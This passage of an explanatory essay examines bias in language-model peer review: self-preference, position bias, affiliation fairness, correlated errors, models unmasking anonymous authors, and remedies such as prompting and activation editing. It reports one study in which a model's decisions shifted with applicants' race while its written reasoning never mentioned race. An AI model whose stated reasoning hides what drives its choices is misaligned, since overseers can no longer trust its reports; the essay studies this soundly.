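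Most of this apparent preference came from differences in paper quality. Model-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions, and model-assisted reviews gave weak submissions higher scores whether or not a model had helped write them. When Sharma and colleagues compared model-assisted reviews with other reviews of the same paper, the extra score for model-assisted papers shrank to about 0.10 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). It was not significant at any single level of quality either. But only 333 model-assisted papers entered that last comparison, so it could have missed a small preference.

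*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study, found a clearer preference. It matched 100 human papers with 100 papers that DeepSeek models had written on the same topics. In the current version of the study, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the machine-written papers 0.33, 0.17 and 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. The results in the machine-written papers were predictions, since nobody had run the experiments. GPT-5.5 showed a larger preference than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though DeepSeek models had written the papers, which suggests a preference shared across models rather than egocentric bias.

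Human annotators compared the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in the models' scores, with two judgements per pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7%) and the machine-written one in 10 (33.3%). Chance could easily produce this difference, but the result suggests that people did not share the models' strong preference for those 15 machine-written papers.

Li and colleagues also had a model polish human papers without changing their content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. This test is closer to a counterfactual audit, and it indicates that wording alone can raise a score. All three model reviewers also scored papers about risks or failures 0.31 to 0.48 points below papers about new methods, when the papers were matched on human scores. The models therefore can't have copied this gap from those human reviewers.

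### Selection bias

A judge has a selection bias if the order or label of the options affects its choice. Dai and colleagues cite research in which GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to choose option "C" and a Llama model option "A". They suggest that some positions and labels may be more common among the answers in the training data.

In Laurito's experiment, models saw each pair of texts in both orders, so Żatuchin could count how often order decided the outcome. In the median run, the model chose by position instead of content for 40% of the items. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92% of the time in one run. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same test on the same day.

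People are also sensitive to order, but a bias that varies in direction between models and in strength between runs doesn't look like a copy of one human bias. Researchers could test this directly by training models on multiple-choice questions, with the correct answers distributed differently across the labels for each model.

Selection bias can also make a judge look impartial. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.2 3B had a self-preference of almost exactly zero. But it chose its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and the designated answer just as rarely. It most likely chose by position nearly every time, which would have hidden any other preference.

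Recency bias is harder to classify. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages, then rank them again with invented publication dates added. The dates made the top ten passages newer on average, by up to 4.8 years. Models could have learned this preference from text, since people often have good reason to prefer recent sources, but the team did not test where it came from.

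The experiment probably also exaggerates the effect. Fang and colleagues gave the oldest dates to the passages the model had ranked highest, so any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer. Repeating the test with the same date on every passage would show how much of the change is due to recency.

### Reproduction, amplification and feedback

A model reproduces a human bias if it favors one group over another as much as people do, and amplifies the bias if it favors that group more. Suppose reviewers prefer the paper from the better-known university in 60 of 100 close cases. A model that learned this exactly and sampled its answers according to the learned probabilities would also choose that paper about 60 times. If it always gave its most probable answer, it would choose that paper all 100 times. A model can therefore amplify a bias without any extra prejudice in its training text.

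To tell inherited biases from a model's own, researchers need to compare people and models on the same task. They have done this for choosing references, and models choose more highly cited papers than people do. Hiring audits allow a rougher comparison, in which models exaggerated the human pattern for gender and reversed it for race. No direct comparison exists for affiliation bias in peer review, so it is unknown whether models reproduce, enlarge or shrink the human gap.

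Post-training can also amplify a bias that a pretrained model already has. Itzhak and colleagues measured the certainty effect, an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes. After post-training, it rose from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 but fell from 0.00 to −0.13 in Olmo, so post-training can shift different models in opposite directions.

Feedback occurs when a model's output enters the training text of later models. The first step, model output appearing in public text, is already happening. Sharma and colleagues found substantial machine-written text in 26.65% of ICLR's public reviews in the latest year they examined.

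Some of the models' habits may be entering the human record along with this text. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, 6.1% of the criticisms in posted ICLR reviews drew on the appendix in 2024, 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. If people still did this at the old rate of 8.4% and models did it at a rate of 62.0%, models would have to have written about 36% of the criticisms in 2026. That is plausible, but the team stresses that the timing is only a correlation. A future model trained on these reviews could learn the appendix habit from text that appears to be written by humans.

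Whether a gap then grows depends on amplification. In a simplified model, h is the human gap, g is the current model's gap, w is the share of the next model's training text that comes from the current one, and a is the factor by which training amplifies a gap:

next gap = a × [(1 − w) × h + w × g]

If a is 1 and the first model learns only from human text, the gap stays at h however much machine-written text enters the corpus. Suppose instead the human gap is 0.20 points, a is 1.2 and w is 30%. The first model's gap is then 0.24 points, the second's is about 0.25, and the gaps of later models level off at about 0.26. The gap would grow without limit only if a × w were at least 1. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows that feedback alone does not necessarily make a bias worse.

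Researchers have measured parts of this loop for source bias. Xion and Nejdl found that fine-tuning retrievers on machine-written documents gave them a pronounced preference for such documents. Dai and colleagues cite work on how this preference could escalate as users, data and recommendation systems influence one another. They also warn that egocentric bias could reinforce itself if developers use a model's judgements as rewards to train its successor. No published experiment appears to have followed affiliation bias through a single round of retraining.

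A feedback loop can also form through authors, without any retraining. In Li and colleagues' simulation, a model revised low-scoring papers in response to model-written reviews. One revision raised GPT-5.5's average score for human papers from 4.99 to 5.29. Annotators found that the revisions had addressed 81 of the 174 complaints that rewriting could fix, so some of the papers may really have improved. The rest of the gain may come from text that suits the reviewing model better. Authors who use the same models to prepare their submissions could shift their writing the same way.

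## Whether using an author's affiliation is unfair

Knowing where a bias came from doesn't settle whether it is unfair. An editor could admit that a model learned from human text to trust MIT, and reply that MIT has earned the trust. The case against using affiliation runs as follows:

1. The two manuscripts are identical.
2. The affiliation adds nothing to what the manuscript reveals about the work.
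3. A reviewer should judge the work.
4. So a score that changes with the affiliation is unfair.

The audits use identical manuscripts by design. The dispute is about whether an author's affiliation is evidence about the work and, if it is, whether a reviewer may use it.

### What a manuscript does not show

In an audit, affiliation cannot be evidence of a paper's quality, because researchers attach every university to every paper. Howell and colleagues argue that since the text stays the same, prestige "carries no incremental information about the work being evaluated". An affiliation that still lowers the score is therefore acting as a marker of status, which they call bias.

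The author line in the experiment is random, but the model cannot detect this, so it applies the same rule as it would to ordinary submissions, where the affiliation is real. A doctor who considers a patient's age when reading an unclear scan would also change the diagnosis if someone altered the age on the form, and few people would call that prejudice. If affiliation predicts quality among real submissions, a model that uses it could be accurate on average and still fail every audit of this kind.

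Affiliation might be evidence about things that readers of a laboratory study cannot check, such as whether the authors calibrated their instruments. Readers of a mathematical proof can check every step, so they should learn almost nothing from the author's affiliation. If a model used affiliation only as evidence, affiliation would therefore affect its judgments of laboratory work a lot and its judgments of proofs hardly at all.

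Howell and colleagues' results by field only partly fit this. The editor's penalty for a lower-prestige university was indeed smallest in the physical sciences, which included applied mathematics and statistics. Howell and colleagues suggest that affiliation is a better guide in biology, which depends on expensive laboratories, than in the social sciences, where others can often check claims against public data. That implies a larger penalty in biology, but the penalty was larger in the social sciences. With only three or four papers per group, neither comparison is reliable.

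Even if affiliation is evidence, it isn't obvious that reviewers should use it. That depends largely on what counts as "the work" they are judging. If it is only the manuscript, affiliation is irrelevant. If it includes the experiments behind the manuscript, affiliation may be relevant, but so would the raw data and the code, which are evidence about this author's work rather than other people's.

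### An editor with few places

A second defence is that an editor who can publish only a few papers might turn down a borderline one because a stronger paper will probably arrive from a famous laboratory. Howell and colleagues answer that their model assessed each manuscript alone, with no queue, no capacity limit and no penalty for approving a paper. It therefore cannot have lowered a quality score to save a place for another paper. The effect on recommendations to reject, where this defence would apply, was also barely significant.

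The reply refutes the argument from scarcity, at least as an explanation of the model's scores, but not the argument from evidence, because someone estimating the quality of a single paper has the same reason to use background information as someone choosing among many.

The model's score may go to an editor with a queue of papers. If the model has already lowered the score because of the author's affiliation, and the editor then uses affiliation to break ties, the same fact counts twice. So even an editor who thinks affiliation is relevant has a reason to keep it out of the model's score.

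Editors also don't have to use affiliation when places are scarce. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* reports that Timothy Pleskac's team, which compared the two systems on conference abstracts, recommended anonymous review combined with a lottery among the top submissions. Where reviewers can't reliably tell the best papers apart, a lottery lowers quality only slightly and gives their authors equal chances.

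### When the group average improves accuracy

The argument from evidence has a precise statistical form. A reviewer who wants the most accurate estimate of a paper's quality should combine what the text shows with what is typical of similar papers:

estimate = w × text score + (1 − w) × group average

The estimate of a paper's quality is a weighted average of the text score and the group average. The text score is the reviewer's judgement from the manuscript alone, and the group average is the mean quality of papers from comparable universities. The text score has weight w, between 0 and 1, and the group average has weight 1 − w. Suppose the group average is 6 for well-known universities and 5 for little-known ones, and a manuscript has a text score of 6. With w = 0.5, the estimate is 6.0 if the author works at a well-known university and 5.5 if the author works at a little-known one. With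 w = 0.91, the estimates are 6.0 and 5.91.

The best weight depends on how reliably the reviewer reads:

w = variance of quality within a group / (variance of quality within a group + variance of reading errors)

If both variances are 1, w is 0.5. If the variance of the reading errors is only 0.1, w is 1/1.1, or 0.91, so a careful reader gains little from the group average.

The table shows the average squared error of three rules in this example, assuming that each group submits half of the papers.

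| Rule | Unreliable reader (w = 0.5) | Careful reader (w = 0.91) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text score alone | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| Text score and overall average | 0.556 | 0.093 |
| Text score and group average | 0.500 | 0.091 |

Using the group average gives the smallest error, so people who defend the use of affiliation are right about accuracy. But most of the improvement comes from pulling uncertain scores towards the overall average of 5.5, which treats all authors alike. Adding affiliation removes another 10% of the error for the unreliable reader and about 2% for the careful one.

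That 10% improvement on average puts authors from little-known universities at a disadvantage, even when their papers are equally good. Suppose the editor accepts papers with an estimate above 6. With w = 0.5, a paper from a well-known university then needs a text score above 6, and one from a little-known university needs a score above 7. If both papers have a true quality of 7, reading errors mean that the first passes 84% of the time and the second only 50%. If the editor used the overall average for everyone, both would pass 73% of the time.

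The gain in accuracy also depends on knowing the groups' real averages. If the real gap between the groups is 0.4 points and the reviewer assumes a gap of 1 point, each assumed group average is off by 0.3, while the overall average would be off by 0.2 for each group. If the weight on the text stays the same, ignoring affiliation is more accurate whenever the assumed gap is more than twice the real one. Models may well overestimate the gap, since OpenAI's model exaggerated several real differences in the careers it invented for a study by Howell and colleagues. Past review scores and citations are poor guides to the real gap because status affects both.

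We can't tell from the size of a gap in an audit whether the model is weighing evidence in this way. In the audit of ICLR papers, GPT-4o mini's advantage for higher-ranked universities was about 0.09 points. The formula gives that gap if w = 0.91 and the averages are one point apart, but also if w = 0.5 and the averages are 0.18 points apart. A model with a fixed preference for famous names could produce it too. Testing one model on both abstracts and full papers would help distinguish a fixed preference from weighing evidence, because the gap should shrink with more text if the model is weighing evidence.

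### Unequal rates without unequal quality

Groups can fare differently even if their papers are equally good. Heesen and Romeijn, in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, study biases that come from the statistics of editorial decisions rather than anyone's prejudice. *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* works through an example based on an earlier argument by Heesen.

In the example, authors differ in their average quality, each author's papers vary around that average, and reviewers make errors. All three variances are 1, the mean quality is 0, and the editor accepts a paper if its expected quality is above 2. For an unfamiliar author, the editor expects a quality of two-thirds of the reviewers' score, so the score must exceed 3, which happens for 4.16% of papers. For a familiar author, the editor also knows the author's own average and gives it half the weight. The editor then accepts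 5.12% of papers, although familiar authors are no better as a group. The extra information spreads the editor's estimates more widely, so more of them exceed a high threshold.

A model that has read a lot about some researchers and little about others might be in a similar position, though no audit has tested this. *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* proposes equalising the information instead of hiding the names. In its version of the example, each paper normally gets two reviews, but the editor asks for only one when the author is familiar, and then accepts 4.16% of the papers from each group. Whether a particular paper is accepted can still depend on whether the editor knows its author, so the fairness of this approach depends on whether fairness is owed to groups or to individuals.

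### Fairness to individuals and to groups

Group fairness compares rates. Among the criteria that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define are two of this kind. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in both groups, while equality of opportunity requires the same rate among the papers that deserve acceptance:

demographic parity: P(accept | group 0) = P(accept | group 1)

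equality of opportunity: P(accept | group 0, deserving) = P(accept | group 1, deserving)

Kusner and colleagues propose a criterion for individuals instead. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In slightly simplified notation:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the decision, A is the person's group and X is everything else one can observe. The arrow means setting the group to a given value and working out the consequences, while holding fixed the background factors that the group does not affect.

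The audits share the word "counterfactual" with the definition but test something narrower, because they change the affiliation and keep the paper the same. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that *counterfactual* samples also include the changes that follow from the new attribute. An author who had worked at MIT instead of Savannah State might have had more computing power, a larger sample and colleagues to read the drafts, and so might have written a different paper. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that anyone who applies the definition must first choose which alternative world to compare with the actual one, and keeping the paper the same is one such choice.

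This narrower test is better for peer review. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only things that a person's group does not affect. A manuscript doesn't meet that condition, because an employer's resources help shape it. A reviewer who followed the full definition might have to score a study with 40 participants as though the author had been able to recruit 400. That could make sense when choosing whom to fund, but a journal vouches for the study that took place. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that allow the group to affect the decision in some ways but not others. An audit checks only whether the author line directly affects the score.

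The definition leaves open which attributes deserve protection. Race is a standard example, but employer is not, and a critic could argue that using affiliation is fair because researchers earn their posts. However, affiliation can correlate with race or nationality. If Black researchers are more likely than others to work at historically Black universities such as Savannah State, penalizing papers from Savannah State disproportionately harms them, even when the reviewer doesn't know anyone's race.

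An audit also gives little information about how groups fare overall. A model that ignored the author line might accept 30% of the papers from well-known universities and 20% of the others because the papers differed. It would pass the audit and fail demographic parity. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) notes that meeting the full definition does not necessarily bring fairness between groups either. Conversely, GPT-5.4 mini's hiring decisions were almost even between Black and White applicants overall, but some changed when only the applicant's name was changed.

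Some of these criteria conflict. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that real systems cannot satisfy several group measures at once, such as demographic parity and calibration. A score is calibrated if papers with the same score have the same average true quality in both groups. In the worked example with w = 0.5, the group-average rule is calibrated, because papers with an estimate of 5.5 have an average true quality of 5.5 wherever they come from. Text scores are not calibrated, because papers with a text score of 6 have an average true quality of 6.0 at well-known universities and 5.5 elsewhere.

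An editor who uses affiliation can therefore defend the practice on grounds of accuracy and by a recognised standard of fairness. An author can object that the same text should be treated equally wherever it comes from. In peer review the author has the better case, because the true average quality of papers from each institution is poorly known, and reading more carefully would remove most of the reason for using these averages. Using them also judges authors partly on their colleagues' papers, which they cannot improve as they can their own.

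### Perfect neutrality or the reviewer replaced

An audit compares a model with perfect neutrality, under which the gap would be zero. Howell and colleagues consider this the wrong benchmark and would instead compare the model's sensitivity to status with that of human reviewers, who already show some. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) relays a similar argument about review quality from Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Bloom would compare models with the median reviewer, whom Turner describes as tired, overburdened and unpaid.

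Comparing a model's bias with a human reviewer's is the right way to decide whether to adopt the model, but a score is fair to its author only if the author's affiliation doesn't affect it. Suppose a human reviewer would take 0.5 points off for a little-known university and a model takes off 0.1. Replacing the human with the model makes the process fairer, but the author still loses 0.1 points for a bad reason.

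The comparison should also cover the whole review process, not just the reviewer. If a journal hides authors' names from its human reviewers, a model that sees them may introduce a new bias, however small. If the journal shows reviewers the names, the same model might reduce the existing bias.

### Do better reviews mean fairer reviews?

The strongest evidence that models can review better than people comes from King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a service developed at Harvard that pays experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same manuscripts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared its reviews with the human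 ones. A review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it in both orders of presentation.

Turner reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the model's review in every pair, and that three former journal editors did so in 26 of 30 judgements without knowing that a model had written one of the two. King and Worthington report that the model's review was preferred 87% to 100% of the time across all the comparisons, which included separate areas such as methods and communication. The model's reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews. The model's advantage remained after the researchers rewrote the human reviews in its style, so a preference for that style doesn't explain the result. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, adds that GPT-5.5 still preferred the model's review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when GPT-5.5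 could also read the manuscript.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects several objections: almost all the manuscripts were quantitative, a language model drew up the dimensions of comparison, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. These objections limit how far the result extends, but the result is so lopsided that they are unlikely to reverse it. Erz also thinks that models review papers very well.

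The design cannot show whether the model is fair between authors. The manuscripts carried no names, so no two reviews differed only in who the author was. The authors were also faculty members at Harvard and several other institutions, so probably few came from the kind of university that the audits found at a disadvantage. Claude could also beat the human reviewer every time and still give much better advice on some authors' papers than on others'.

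The reviews were also meant to help authors revise, and Turner notes that the results don't cover the decision on what to publish. Models can be poor at that decision. In Verma (2026), *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 anonymised papers from a 2017 computational-linguistics conference that had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. GPT-4o and three others accepted nearly all of the papers, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. Equal leniency isn't unfair to any author relative to the others, but a model that writes useful comments can still make poor decisions about what to publish.

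King and Worthington's result weakens the case for using affiliation. Claude outperformed well-paid experts without knowing who had written the papers, so a reviewer can be very useful without that information. If models also judge quality more accurately from the text, the weight w rises and the group average adds less. A lower rate of false claims suggests greater accuracy but does not prove it.

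### When only some papers get a model's help

Equally good papers can also receive different scores because some reviewers use a language model, which has nothing to do with the papers' authors. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector on 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 and estimated that at least 15.8% were written with a model's help. When an AI-assisted review and an unassisted review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted review gave the higher score 53.4% of the time.

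To find the effect on acceptance, the team selected papers with exactly one AI-assisted review. They matched each with a paper on a similar topic that had the same number of reviews, all by humans, and the same scores in all but one. The conference accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often. Among borderline papers, whose matched scores averaged between 5 and 6, it accepted 73.6% of those with only human reviews, and the rate was 4.9 points higher for those with an AI-assisted review.

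If the estimate is right, AI-assisted reviews led to about one extra acceptance for every 20 borderline papers. The effect may not be entirely causal, because reviewers decided whether to use a model, and those who did may have been more generous anyway. The models of that time are also out of date. But the problem remains whenever some reviewers use a model and others don't. Authors cannot choose which kind of reviewer they get, and if the number of places is fixed, each extra acceptance displaces another paper.

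The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence avoided that inequality by giving an official model-written review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system finished in less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. Each review was clearly labelled, contained no score or recommendation, and was added to at least two human reviews without replacing any. Reviewing was double-blind, and the organisers also checked the output for anything that revealed the authors' identities, so affiliation had little chance to influence the reviews.

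The human reviewers still made the final decisions. Among the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said the model's review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. Such a change could be for the better, since 46.6% agreed that the review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch. But respondents also judged the model's reviews more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues, and any such tendency could affect all 22,977 papers.

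A small bias can affect many papers when a model judges a large number of them. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini recommended rejection 0.5 percentage points more often for papers from lower-prestige universities. If a conference showed the author line to a model with that bias, the model would recommend rejecting about 50 more of every 10,000 papers from such universities.

### Errors that repeat

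Editors ask several people to review a paper partly because their errors tend to cancel out. How far they cancel depends on how similar they are. If each of n reviewers makes errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ, then:

variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The variance falls to a third if the three reviewers' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but it doesn't fall at all if the reviewers are copies of a model that always make the same error (ρ = 1). For values of ρ in between, the variance stays above ρσ² however many reviewers the editor adds.

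*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured ρ for copies of the same model that answered 50 forecasting questions. The average was 0.679, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the formula, even an unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. Forecasting differs from reviewing, but running one model ten times on a manuscript would probably also provide less information than ten independent reviews.

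Using models from different companies may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These figures overstate how alike the models are, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Jo (2026) similarly warns in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if neither depends on the other. Whether they agree "too much" therefore depends on the baseline.

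Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. On a test with three wrong options per question, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to reviewing. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their ratings and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Three such models would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent raters, although mistakes in the human ratings could explain part of this correlation.

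The formula applies to people too. If most human reviewers favour famous universities, adding more reviewers will not remove that bias. A human panel has an advantage only for errors that differ from person to person. These errors seem to be large, since reviewers' scores agreed only weakly at the WSDM conference.

The difference affects authors most when they resubmit a rejected paper to another journal. They usually get new reviewers, who may not share the quirk that led to the first rejection. If the next journal uses the same model, the paper faces the same quirk again. Kim and colleagues simulated the equivalent in hiring, with 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20% got none, and if all the firms had used the same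 model, 75% would have got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable for the job. The number of interviews is the same in all three cases, but shared errors concentrate the rejections on the same people.

A shared error is at least easier to find than thousands of separate ones. AAAI-26 recruited more than 28,000 committee members, and nobody could test each of them for affiliation bias. But one audit of a model applies to every review that version writes with the same instructions.

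## Ways to reduce inherited bias, and how far they work

An editor who wants a model to ignore where authors work can change its instructions or what it reads. A developer can also change the model's internal calculations or its training. A survey by Dai and colleagues sorts remedies into five classes, all meant to bring a system's results closer to a target distribution. The last column of the table, which is not from the survey, applies each class to peer review.

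| Class | What it does | Possible use in peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Adds examples, often synthetic, that the data lack | Add copies of training reviews with the universities swapped |
| Data filtering | Keeps only the data or results that fit the target | Remove training reviews that comment on an author's employer |
| Rebalancing | Changes how much each group counts | Give more weight to reviews of papers from little-known universities |
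| Regularisation | Adds a constraint to training | Penalise the model when its score depends on the author line |
| Prompting | Asks the model for results that fit the target | Tell the model to ignore affiliations |

Deleting the author line, the simplest remedy, fits none of these classes. A model can't respond to a university that isn't in its prompt, so deletion removes the effect that counterfactual audits measure, unless the model can infer who wrote the paper.

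### Hiding the author from the model

A program can strip names, affiliations, email addresses and acknowledgements from every manuscript before a model reads it. Howell and colleagues recommend this and point out that an editor can enforce anonymity more strictly with a model than with people. A human reviewer may have heard the author present the work at a conference. A model without internet access has only its prompt and what it learned in training, and the editor can inspect the prompt.

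What a model learned in training can be enough for it to identify a paper's author. GPT-4o mini recognised who had written six of the ten articles that Howell and colleagues used in their study. The team then changed the titles and abstracts and checked that the model no longer recognised the papers. This works in an experiment, but a journal that did it would be reviewing a slightly different paper from the one the author submitted.

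Newer models can often name an author of a paper that wasn't in their training data. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave several models 120 language-processing papers posted in October 2026. The models had no web access and no list of candidate authors. Claude Fable 5.2, whose training data ended in June, named at least one author for 46% of the papers. It did so for 72% of the papers that cited their authors' own work and 42% of those that didn't, so disguising self-citations would remove only one clue to authorship.

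Models can identify a paper's author partly because they know who works on what. For 34 of the papers, the team gave Claude Opus 5.5 only five keywords and asked it to name two researchers working on the problem. One of the two was an author 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When the model was given the full text and asked to name the author, it was right 76% of the time. The sample is small and the question changed between tests, but the full text seems to reveal more about who wrote a paper than the topic does. Rewriting the papers to disguise their style only lowered Opus 5.5's success rate from 35% to 31%.

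*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested an older model, Qwen2.5 72B, on abstracts alone. The model chose the true author from five candidates 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers. The human figure is suspiciously low, since random guessing would give 20%, so chance is a safer baseline, and the model did about twice as well as that. Much of its success came from matching topics. When the other candidates came from unrelated fields, the model's shortlist of most likely authors contained the right one 84% of the time. When they worked on closely related problems, this fell to between 52% and 62%, depending on how the team had found them.

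Recognition also depends on fame, and this matters more for fairness than the average recognition rate. Desai and colleagues asked models how well they knew each writer, then compared the answers with how often the models correctly named the writers of papers, reviews, stories and online comments. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified about 60% of texts by writers they rated as very familiar, and at most about 4% of texts by writers they rated as unknown. Anonymous review therefore hides obscure authors much better than famous ones. It should work better against affiliation bias than against bias toward famous people, since an unknown researcher at MIT no longer benefits from the university's name once the author line is removed.

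These experiments tested whether models could name a text's author when asked directly. A model that can do this may not use the author's identity when it reviews a paper, and none of the experiments tested whether it does. One could test this by comparing a model's scores for anonymous papers before and after restoring the true author line. If the model had already used the author's identity, restoring the line should change its scores less for papers whose authors it can identify than for papers by equally famous authors it can't identify.

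Search tools create another gap in blinding. According to Biswas and colleagues, the system that reviewed papers for AAAI-26 could search the web when it assessed a paper's significance. It was told to cite only published work, but a model could still find a preprint and read the names on it. Checking the finished review for names would not reveal this if the model never mentioned them. To blind such a system fully, the organisers would also have to block search results that match the submission.

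### Telling the model to be fair

Instructing a model not to discriminate takes almost no effort and works well in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination. With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

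The gaps returned when the team added ordinary details about the employer. Given the name, location and published culture statement of the technology company Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's statement, which the team suspected were the cause, made little difference.

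Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions might well put a similar instruction in its prompt. The bias also didn't show in the written reasoning. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

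The experiment shows that a warning can work in a simple test and fail in use, so an organiser should test the exact prompt that the reviewing system will use, including the guidelines and the acceptance rate. The models in the experiment favoured Black applicants and women, so the prompts' failure there may not apply to a preference for famous universities.

The closest evidence on academic prestige comes from a study of paper recommendations by Jinadu and colleagues, in which instructions reduced mentions of authority more than its influence on choices. Strong instructions to judge only the abstract made all eight models less sensitive to swapped credentials, but a milder request to ignore fame and citation counts seemed to make the three most capable models more sensitive. The share of changed recommendations rose from 21.2% to 26.0% in GPT-5.4, from 27.6% to 32.0% in Gemini 3 Flash and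 from 26.4% to 28.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these increases was statistically significant alone, though the three together were (p = 0.02). Listing the details to ignore may draw attention to them, but the study did not test this explanation.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and gender at all. Their method relies on the finding that models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of their activations. To find the direction for race, they gave a model texts that differed in signs of race and averaged its activations for each group. They then took the difference between the two averages and rescaled it to allow for how much each activation normally varies. They repeated this for gender and for every layer of the model.

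While the model reads a résumé, the method moves each activation v to a neutral point along that direction:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

Here u is the direction, with length 1, and ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activation v lies along it. The neutral point b is halfway between the two groups' averages. Suppose texts with White-associated names average 4 along the race direction and texts with Black-associated names average 2, so b is 3. Activations that measure 3.8 and 2.1 would both move to 3. The rest of each activation stays the same.

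In the four open models tested, the edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5, even with the company details that had made the warnings ineffective. The researchers found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the edit worked on real résumés. These results are better than those of an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which, according to Karvonen and Marks, removed about half the bias and transferred poorly between prompts.

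The intervention lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. Simply setting the race and gender directions to zero damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

In one test, the researchers removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black institution, such as Morehouse College, or a mostly White one of similar standing, such as Emory University. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the race edit removed most of the gap. Applying the same edit to a reviewing model could help explain why Savannah State, which is also historically Black, did so badly in the audit of ICLR papers. If the model still marked the university down, that would be evidence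 that the cause was its low rank rather than race.

To edit out prestige itself, researchers could find its direction by comparing a model's activations for the same papers under famous and obscure affiliations. This might be harder than editing out race, because a model may represent "from a famous university" and "good research" in similar ways if its training text linked them. Removing prestige could then make the model worse at recognising good research, so researchers would have to check that the edited model still separated strong papers from weak ones. Editing also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually give customers. A journal editor using such a model would depend on the developer to make the edit.

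### Changing the training

Changing the training text is the most direct way to reduce a bias learned from it, but the effects are hard to predict. Removing or filtering sources gave mixed results in the experiments by Yahia and colleagues. For example, leaving out FLAN, a collection of instruction examples, lowered the overall stereotype score on one test but raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance. Training several copies and keeping the least biased one isn't reliable either, because the copy closest to neutral on one test was not the closest on the other.

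The team concludes that developers should address bias during pretraining. But bias rose together with basic language ability, so developers can't avoid the stereotypes just by stopping training once the model has learned the language.

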